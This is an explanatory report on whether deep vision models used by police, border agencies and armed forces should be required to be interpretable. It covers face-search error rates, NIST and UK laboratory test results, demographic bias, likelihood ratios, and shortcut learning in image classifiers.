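# Interpretability requirements for deep vision models in courts, defence and identification

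## What would it mean to require that a vision model be interpretable?

A deep vision model is a neural network with many layers, trained on images to classify, detect or compare what new images show. Police forces use such models to search for faces, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and armed forces to find vehicles and other objects in aerial imagery. An interpretability requirement is a rule that allows an agency to use a model, or rely on its output, only if people can understand how the model works or why it gave that output. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether there should be such a rule, partly because "understand" has several meanings, and a model can be understandable in one sense but not another.

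A police face search illustrates most of the things an interpretability requirement could mean. Suppose a shop's security camera records a theft. An officer takes a still of the thief's face, called the probe, and searches it against the force's custody photographs, called the gallery. Within seconds, the system returns a row of named faces, with the most similar first. Somebody may soon have to defend the step from the picture to a name.

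### From the still to the name

A face recognition algorithm consists of a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

After the detector finds the face in the still, the software turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 or 256 pixels a side. That is too coarse to show individual hairs or skin pores. Forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts, value such detail because a mark that appears in one photograph and not in the other can establish that they show different people. If an examiner justifies a match by pointing to a tiny scar, that scar is unlikely to be why the algorithm gave a high score.

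The feature extractor is the deep vision model itself. Its first layer takes weighted averages of the pixels to produce a set of smaller images that hold coarse patterns, then passes these through a non-linear function. The next layer does the same to that output with different weights. After many layers, the result is a list of numbers, often 512, which engineers call an embedding or template. To train the network, the developer feeds it photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, each labelled with the person's identity. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.

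The comparator is usually a short piece of code. It treats two templates *a* and *b* as arrows in a space with 512 dimensions and measures how far apart they lie. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of both arrows. A result near 1 means the arrows point almost the same way. Each vendor converts the result to its own scale to get the similarity score.

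A score of 0.95 does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. No standard governs these scores, and some vendors use a scale of 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or even 0 to 19,000. The National Academies warn against treating any of them as a probability. In an affidavit available from NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, a defence expert likewise says that a score of 99 per cent beside a defendant's photograph does not mean a 99 per cent chance that the defendant is the person in the probe image.

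The operator can turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system reports as matches. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but also makes the system miss some true matches. Police in Britain use a threshold with live cameras. The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines an alert as the notification sent when a face in the video stream scores above the threshold against a face on the watchlist.

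The search for the shop thief would usually have no threshold. In criminal investigations, according to the National Academies, the system ranks the gallery by score and returns the top candidates, however low they score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the UK's Police National Database, assumed lists of up to 200 faces, which more than one officer typically reviews. There is a decent reason to return even low-scoring candidates. In a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, one algorithm searched 12 million mugshots with a badly blurred photograph and ranked the right person 16th, a match that a threshold might well have hidden.

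The drawback is that the list always has somebody at the top, so the search returns a name even if the police have never photographed the thief. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) observes that most academic research on face search avoids this problem by assuming that everyone in a probe image is also in the gallery.

An object detector, the kind of model that armed forces run on drone and satellite images, takes a whole image and returns a set of boxes, each with a category such as "truck" and a confidence score. It has no gallery and does not identify people, but the operator can set a threshold on its scores too. It makes different mistakes, such as missing a truck or labelling a tractor as a missile launcher. But it also consists of trained layers and is opaque for the same reason.

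### Opacity and secrecy

It was once easy to say what a face recognition system measured. In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe built one that compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, between landmarks that a person had marked on each photograph. Anyone could read the 20 numbers and object to one of them. Hand-designed features worked well only on controlled photographs, and after 2014 vendors largely replaced them with deep networks. These are far more accurate, but the numbers they compute have no labels to show what each one measures.

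In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) ran 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people through a face network and checked what information each of the 512 numbers in the template carried. Every number helped to tell people apart. About 72 per cent also varied with gender, and about 55 per cent with the direction in which the head was turned. No single number stood for a feature such as the nose. Using only 16 numbers, picked at random, the team could still separate people well (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). They concluded that meaning lies in directions across the space formed by all 512 numbers, so reading single numbers will not reveal it. In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) have since identified some nameable features, such as baldness, in the templates of four models, though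 they describe mechanistic work in biometrics as limited.

The network that Parde and colleagues studied was opaque even though they had full access to it. No vendor was withholding anything, but they still had to run experiments to learn what its numbers represented. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for neural networks in general in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

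The phrase "black box" blurs two separate problems, complexity and secrecy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models whose owners will not disclose them. Rudin's main example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its formula is proprietary, yet a model with three rules that use only age and past crimes predicts about as accurately. The difficulty of the prediction problem is therefore a poor reason for preventing defendants from checking COMPAS.

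Commercial face recognition is usually both secret and hard to interpret. Vendors hold the architecture, training objective and training data as trade secrets. A court or regulator can address the secrecy by ordering disclosure of facts about a system, such as its error rates, test reports or source code. But a defence team that obtained the whole model would receive a very large table of weights that even the vendor cannot explain. A few face recognition algorithms are already open source, and their templates are still unreadable.

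### What "interpretable" can mean

An interpretability requirement is supposed to reduce opacity, but *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word has no agreed technical meaning and that researchers who call a model interpretable are often talking about different properties. Lipton sorts these properties into transparency (how the model works) and post hoc explanation (what else can be learned from the model), then divides transparency further.

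In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. A person with a calculator could do this for the comparator in a face search, but the feature extractor involves far too many calculations. A weaker standard, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Bledsoe's distances met this requirement, unlike the 512 numbers. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution for some simple models, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton also points out that simple types of model are not automatically transparent. A decision tree can be so deep, or a linear model can have so many variables, that a compact neural network would be easier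 to follow, so a law that only banned neural networks would not ensure transparency.

Three terms from this literature matter for any rule about vision models, and Sharkey and colleagues trace a separate line of research behind each.

*Mechanistic understanding* is a tested account of which internal parts of a trained network compute what, and how they produce its output. Sharkey and colleagues give a practical criterion for it: people understand a network's decisions if they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. This criterion is sensible but not yet official. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so a legislature that wanted to require mechanistic understanding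 would have to write its own. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the field's work as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For images it is often a heat map, which colours the regions where a change would most affect the output. The method doesn't alter the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The concern is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model computed. Rudin argues that it can never match perfectly, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and the original would be redundant. That seems right, but it leaves open how large the mismatch is and whether it affects the case in question.

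An *inherently interpretable model* avoids the mismatch because its builders constrain it so that people can directly read the steps it uses to reach an output. The three-rule rival to COMPAS is an example. Rudin holds that such models often do about as well as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage and that interpretability is much harder to define, but maintains that developers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

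### Three demands that go by one name

In the case of the man whose photograph came up first, someone who says the police should not have relied on an uninterpretable model might want any of three things for him.

One possible requirement is that experts understand the model as a whole before any police force deploys it. Garrett and Rudin (2024), a law professor and a computer scientist, come close to this when they call for a right to "glass box" AI, meaning AI that people can fully interpret, in all criminal cases. Read strictly, that right would rule out using a present-day face network to search for the shop thief, however good the network's record.

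Requiring interpretability could also mean that the man himself must be told why the system picked him. Garrett bases this on due process, the principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away their liberty, and told Duke Law School (2026) that "A black box system offers no notice." Discussing European rules on automated decisions, Lipton suggested that a useful explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and must come with some way of changing the decision if they do. This second condition is contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an output and have it corrected. If the man is told that "the eyes and jaw are similar" but nobody can check whether the network used those features, he can't contest the explanation.

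Requiring disclosure is less demanding than requiring interpretability, and may be more useful. The man's lawyer would want to know which product and version the police used, whether anyone edited the probe, what the threshold was if there was one, how the system had performed in tests, and who else was on the list. A vendor or police force can answer these questions without understanding the network's weights. The NACDL affidavit explains that the list matters because it may show that the algorithm rated somebody else as more similar to the probe than the defendant was. Knowing that could well help this man more than a complete account of the network's layers.

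A requirement that someone understand the model and a requirement that its output be explained can each be met without the other. A vendor might understand its model thoroughly and tell the defendant nothing, and an officer might hand over a heat map from a network that nobody understands.

Which of these requirements has any force depends a good deal on the setting. In court, a face match can appear as evidence or in the account of how the police found a suspect. Police forces often call a match an investigative lead, meaning that it may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. A defendant has a lawyer and some time, so the defence can use explanations and disclosed records.

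In defence, models that detect objects can help people find and select targets. People in a targeted building cannot contest the model's output before an attack, so it is the commanders, operators and testers who must understand the system.

Identification covers both everyday checks and police searches. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* distinguishes checking a person against one stored image, as a phone does, from looking for a person in a list of known faces. When a passport gate wrongly rejects a traveller, an officer compares the traveller's face with the passport, and the traveller may not need to know why the gate rejected them.

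### The case for testing alone

That last example suggests a rival view, on which an interpretability requirement is a mistake. On this view, people are justified in using a model if it gives the right answer often enough under the conditions in which they will use it. Testers can establish that without knowing what any of the 512 numbers stands for. Lipton sets out the reasoning without quite endorsing it. If trusting a model just means being confident that it performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Courts hear eyewitnesses even though, as Lipton points out, human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match or surpass people at complex tasks.

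Lipton answers the rival view by arguing that people ask for interpretations when the test score has left something out. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier that labels every orange object a basketball will score well on new photographs from that collection but will mislabel pumpkins in other photographs. Orangeness here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but fails elsewhere.

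Someone who wants to rely on testing alone therefore needs more than benchmark performance, which is accuracy measured on a fixed set of test images. They need validation, which is testing that the system works for a stated use under the conditions of that use. Benchmark conditions can differ considerably from those conditions. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software, the 401 people who supplied the probe images posed for photographs that had to be in focus and show the whole face, unlike a blurred still from a camera on a shop ceiling. The laboratory cautioned that the quality of real probes varies and that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit.

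## What does a benchmark score show about a face recognition system?

Vendors of face recognition software often quote their rankings in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST their algorithms as compiled programs, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the submissions as "compiled black-box libraries" and for that reason doesn't explain how they work. These rankings are the most widely quoted evidence about face recognition, and they measure only performance.

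### How NIST counts errors

In the one-to-one test, which resembles the check at a passport gate, the algorithm compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Besides the false match rate, NIST measures the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs that the algorithm wrongly rejects. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so NIST sets every algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate and then compares the false non-match rates, as Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* explains.

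The one-to-many test resembles the police search for the shop thief. NIST assembles a gallery, searches it for people who are in it, and counts the searches that fail to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. It also searches for people who are not in the gallery. The share of those searches that return anybody is the false positive identification rate. This rate is per search, whereas the false match rate is per comparison, and one search of a national database can involve millions of comparisons. Mistaking the false match rate for the rate per search therefore makes a system look far safer than it is.

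NIST's 2019 one-to-many test used frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photographs and "wild" images that were not taken for face recognition. NIST's one-to-one tests also use visa and border photographs. One collection in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) spans 17 years, which makes it possible to measure how much ageing reduces accuracy.

The leading algorithms are very accurate on good photographs. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* reports that in 2020 the best one-to-one algorithms rejected only 0.25 to 0.35 per cent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a false negative rate of 0.15 per cent for the Japanese vendor NEC in the harder one-to-many test. The leaders of the one-to-one ranking changed little between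 January and March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In its August 2026 press release, *IDEMIA Public Security reinforces leadership in trusted biometrics*, the French vendor Idemia announced first places in one-to-many searches, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people, and said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent. A first place shows only how a vendor compares with others, so a police force would still need the error rate on images like its own.

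### Who gets falsely matched

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that African American women had the highest rates of false positives in one-to-many searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, so a buyer needn't give up accuracy to get a fairer system.

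False match rates still differ between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, and measures how often each algorithm confuses two people from the same group. The best system at that time falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to Federation of American Scientists research cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face comparison vendor CaraComp. The ratio may be this large in good part because the system so rarely confuses the men. NIST sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is only 3 in 100,000. The rate for the worst-affected group could still look small at a passport gate, but it would produce many false matches in a search of millions of faces.

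The two kinds of error also need different remedies. False negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height catches very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography helps with both problems. It doesn't fix false positives, which occur even with pristine images because the algorithm generally gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from some groups. NIST suggests that this can happen when a group is under-represented in the training data.

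### One search, a million comparisons

Suppose a force searches a gallery of one million people with an algorithm whose false match rate is 1 in 1,000,000. The culprit has a 50 per cent chance of being in the gallery, and if he is there, the algorithm finds him 95 per cent of the time. Each search then produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true matches on average. It also compares the probe with about a million innocent people, which produces about one false match. The share of reported matches that are right is

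$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+1}\approx 0.32$$

About two thirds of the people this system reports are innocent, even though its false match rate is 1 in 1,000,000. If the rate were 1 in 100,000,000, each search would produce an average of 0.475 correct matches and 0.01 false ones, so about 98 per cent of the reported matches would be right.

Even for the better algorithm, the share falls from 98 to about 71 per cent if the gallery holds 19 million faces instead of one million. With one million faces but only a 5 per cent chance that the culprit is among them, it falls to about 83 per cent. NIST can't supply that probability, because it depends on who commits the crimes that a force investigates and whether the force has arrested them before.

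The example also assumes that comparisons are independent, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of a false match. Strictly, the average of one false match per search doesn't need independence. It needs one in a million to be the right average rate for this probe and this gallery. Independence matters for the chance that a search returns at least one innocent person, which would be

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

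Look-alikes make both calculations unreliable. A probe that resembles one man in the gallery probably also resembles his brother, so many searches produce no false matches while others produce several. The average false match rate may also mislead, because a tester who pairs strangers at random will often pair an old man with a young woman, and any decent algorithm can tell them apart. *Demographic effects on estimates of automatic face recognition performance*, an older study of three leading algorithms combined, found that both the measured accuracy and the threshold needed for a given false alarm rate changed when researchers paired strangers of the same race or gender. A face search, however, looks for the most similar faces among a million. If the look-alikes in a particular gallery raised the average rate to 1 in 100,000, fewer than 5 per cent of the reported matches in the first example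 would be right.

NIST warns that this kind of calculation does not apply to some one-to-many algorithms, because they don't simply make a million separate comparisons and sort the results. Testers have to run actual searches and count the errors.

### The UK's tests of police software

The National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the algorithm used for face searches of the UK's Police National Database. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. The right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and the software failed to process the remaining photograph. With no threshold, accuracy was close to perfect for every group.

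The results differ when the person is not in the gallery. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches of this kind, and the table shows how their results depended on the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned, if in the gallery | Somebody returned, if the person is absent | Same, for Black women | Same, for white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
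| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The same algorithm could therefore pass or fail a fairness test depending on one setting. With that setting at 0.90, it returned no innocent people, but it missed 13 per cent of the Black people who were in the gallery and 9 per cent of the white people. At 0.80, it returned somebody in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.4 per cent for Black men, so reporting results by race alone would have hidden most of the problem.

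The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the gallery. On the laboratory's photographs, this implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, roughly 100 times as many as the test gallery. If false matches rise in proportion to gallery size, a rate of 2.7 per cent becomes nearly three innocent candidates per search. This estimate is rough because the test gallery was balanced by race and sex and the national one isn't, but it shows why the 2.7 per cent rate should not be applied to real searches.

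*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

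That fall is much larger than would be expected from the laboratory's results, where the algorithm lost only about 8 per cent of its true matches even at a threshold of 0.90. Most of the lost candidates may have been the wrong people, which would be a good reason to keep the higher threshold. Or real probes may be so much worse than the test photographs that true matches also get low scores, which would be a reason to doubt the laboratory's hit rates. The two percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, testers would have to run searches with real surveillance images of people whose identities they already knew.

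The Home Office has bought a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, Idemia's algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. True matches scored from 3,981 to 18,922, while no search for an absent person produced a score above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 therefore gave no missed or false matches for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the algorithm found 95.3 per cent of Black men but 90.2 per cent of Black women.

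This is a strong result, but it does not show that the false positive rate is zero. Even if the 3,914 searches for absent people had been independent, finding no false positives would only rule out rates above about 1 in 1,300 with 95 per cent confidence. The probes showed only 401 people, so the searches were not independent and the uncertainty is greater. The laboratory also excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other fell in the range typical of true matches. The Home Office plans to use the algorithm on a much larger gallery than the one tested.

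Test results also go out of date as vendors release new versions. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased than version 5.5, which the police were still using. The current version is 5.9. A result applies only to one version of one product at a given threshold. The laboratory has since tested Corsight's Apollo 4, which searches live video, and Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63.

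### Bad photographs and long lists

Police don't always choose suitable probe images. Inspectors from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that officers had uploaded blurred photographs and images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory's results come from sharp photographs, so they are little guide to how the software performs on a blurred face, or on the wrong face in a crowded picture.

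When the culprit isn't in the gallery, searching without a threshold puts innocent people on every list, but it spreads these errors more evenly between groups than searching with one. In the Cognitec test, which used equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 20 per cent of the top candidates without a threshold and white men 13 per cent. At a threshold of 0.70, the shares were 37 and 4 per cent. Only about a third of the searches at that threshold returned anybody, so it reduced the number of false candidates in every group but made their shares less equal. A police force that aimed only for equal shares would therefore put more innocent people of every race on its lists.

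The Home Office relies on human review to catch these errors. A trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer checks the result and looks for other evidence. The laboratory did not test this stage, so its false positive rates measure errors in who appears on a list, not in who becomes a suspect. The inspectors examined this stage in 2026. They counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's article. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. The inspectors warned that this could lead to the wrong people being arrested, although forces had reported no wrongful arrests from Police National Database face searches by November 2025, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe.

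Ordinary officers probably can't be relied on to pick the right face from a list, either. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people candidate lists that an algorithm had drawn from a large database of passport photographs. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used such a system every day did no better, while specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. The task is hard because the software lists only faces that look something like the probe.

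### Examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison between human experts and algorithms, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Participants rated 20 deliberately difficult pairs of photographs from +3 (certainly the same person) to −3 (certainly different people). On an accuracy scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the median forensic examiner scored 0.93, the median super-recogniser (a person with an exceptional natural talent for recognising faces) 0.83, and the median student 0.68. Scores varied widely within every group.

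On the same test, the oldest of four algorithms, from 2015, scored 0.68, level with the students, and the newest, from 2017, scored 0.96. Averaging the newest algorithm's judgements with one examiner's gave better results than averaging two examiners' judgements. The test had only 20 pairs, and examiners had up to three months to apply their usual methods. Few police officers have that long when they review a list. Even so, the study showed that algorithms had caught up with the best people in about two years. NIST added the 20 pairs to its own testing in 2019.

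*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) included a proficiency test for forensic laboratories in 14 countries. Examiners, super-recognisers and deep networks reached similar accuracy in different ways. Super-recognisers worked quickly, were biased towards answering "same person" and were sometimes extremely confident when they were wrong. Examiners worked slowly and avoided false identifications. Both groups differed from the networks in which faces they judged similar.

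Examiners and algorithms tend to make different mistakes, which may explain why combining them works so well. But the combination only helps if the examiner judges the faces independently. An officer who sees the software's top-ranked match, perhaps with a score beside it, is no longer giving a fully independent opinion.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the shop thief's case reaches court and the prosecution wants to use the face comparison as evidence. Since a raw similarity score isn't a probability, it would be little help to a jury. Forensic scientists can convert it into a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often such a score occurs when two photographs show the same person than when they show different people:

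$$LR=\frac{p(\text{score}\mid\text{same person})}{p(\text{score}\mid\text{different people})}$$

To take some invented figures, suppose that scores close to 0.80 occur in 2 per cent of same-person comparisons and in 1 in 100,000 comparisons between different people. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.00001 = 2,000. This does not mean that the odds are 2,000 to 1 that the defendant is the thief. The jury would have to multiply the ratio by the odds based on everything else in the case:

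$$\text{odds after}=LR\times\text{odds before}$$

If any of a million people were equally likely to be the thief, the odds before the comparison are about 1 to a million, and a ratio of 2,000 raises them to only 1 to 500. If other evidence has already narrowed the field to ten people, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same ratio raises them to about 222 to 1. For a man whom the police found only by searching a large gallery, the first calculation is much closer to the truth. The prosecution can't count the search as independent evidence that narrowed the field and then count the score again.

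A laboratory can calculate the ratio without knowing what happens inside the network. It collects many pairs of photographs of known people, runs them through the software, and estimates how often each score occurs among same-person and different-person pairs. Choosing the photographs is the difficult part. If the probe in the case is a blurred still from a ceiling camera, the laboratory needs blurred stills from ceiling cameras. The different-person pairs should also resemble the real alternatives. If the still clearly shows a young Black woman, comparisons with random members of the public will make a high score look rarer than it is among people who could plausibly be mistaken for her.

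The laboratory then has to check the method on new people. The ratios are calibrated if, for example, comparisons that receive a ratio of 1,000 really are 1,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. A standard summary is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Brümmer and du Preez proposed in 2006 for recognising speakers by their voices:

$$C_{llr}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2(1+LR_j)\right]$$

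The first sum penalises low ratios for the *N<sub>s</sub>* same-person pairs, and the second penalises high ratios for the *N<sub>d</sub>* different-person pairs. A method that always returned a ratio of 1, which would give the jury no information, would have a cost of 1, and an ideal method would approach 0. The penalty is larger for more confident errors. For two different people, a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10 to the second sum, while a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6.

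Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim (2017), in *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods used for forensic evidence evaluation*, recommend that laboratories set pass marks in advance for calibration and other properties, including how well a method works on new data. The amount of data limits the claims an expert can justify. A laboratory with 10,000 different-person pairs has no direct evidence about scores that occur once in a million such comparisons, so a very large likelihood ratio would depend mostly on the shape of the curve the laboratory fitted. When the vendor updates the network, the scores change, so the laboratory must calibrate and test the new version before anyone relies on it in court.

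## Can a vision model be right for the wrong reasons?

Error rates show how often a model is right, but not why. Lipton's classifier that labels every orange object a basketball is an invented example of a shortcut. Researchers have since found real shortcuts in models that had passed testing. These discoveries are some of the best evidence for requiring interpretability, so the methods behind them matter.

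### How training produces shortcuts

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network comes to rely on any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task, because using it reduces errors during training. Simple cues have an advantage. If nearly every photograph of a boat shows water, the network can reduce its errors more easily by responding to water than by responding to hulls.

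The developer then tests the network on images held back from training. These usually come from the same collection, so the cue predicts the label there too, and a network that relies on it gets a high score. The network fails only on images where the cue is missing or appears beside the wrong object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is the standard reference on this process.

Stojnić and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by assigning each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people can hardly see. In some versions of the training set, most images had their category's setting, and in others the settings were largely random. The stronger the link between category and setting, the better the networks did on test images compressed in the same way, but networks trained with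 a strong link did worse on the original test images.

Relying on context is sometimes reasonable, since a blurred shape on a runway is probably an aeroplane. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues that backgrounds help with recognition and that researchers are too quick to dismiss them as spurious. But relying on a background does harm when its link to the object changes.

### The horse and the source tag

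*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on a 2007 benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent scores on categories such as horses. Heat maps showed that one responded to the horse and rider, while the other responded mostly to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made this classifier's response much weaker, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari made the classifier label the car a horse.

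The classifier that relied on the tag used an older technique rather than a deep network. The deep network responded to the horse, but it recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of their photographs. Software had added the padding because the network accepted only square images, and the padding on photographs of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories, and found it only after a program had sorted the heat maps into groups with similar patterns.

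In both cases inspection found the fault and edited images confirmed it. A test on photographs from elsewhere, which wouldn't have had the tag, would probably also have exposed the model's reliance on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues named such faults after Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed able to count but was responding to his questioners' posture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst established this from the horse's behaviour alone, by showing that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

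### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks in the same way as several of these models. They used 112,120 negative images from one US hospital and 408 images, about three quarters of them positive, that others had gathered from journal figures and websites. Almost any difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

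The table compares the results with those of two other medical studies, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model detects | New images from the training sources | Images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (US hospital and online images) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 (hospitals in one Spanish region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Pneumonia (two US hospital systems) | 0.931 | 0.815 |
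| High-risk findings in images of the larynx | 0.89 | 0.85 and 0.88 |

The first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues had expected a smaller drop with the Spanish data, because the positive and negative images came from the same region, but the drop was just as large.

The pneumonia figures come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, an older study. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the study's combined test set, so much of the network's 0.931 could have come from recognising the hospital. But a large drop in performance isn't inevitable. The larynx model from *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* did nearly as well in Greece and Spain as on its original test set.

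The team behind the COVID-19 study first found that the networks performed worse on outside data. They then ruled out some innocent explanations. Simpler models also did badly on outside data, and the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it. After that, they used heat maps to find out what the networks were responding to. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the corners of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

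To check the maps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of a positive result rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping random patches of the same size had a greater effect in only about 4 of 1,000 tries. The network still classified the positive X-ray as positive, but with less confidence.

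The team had to build its own models because the original researchers had published instructions but not trained networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

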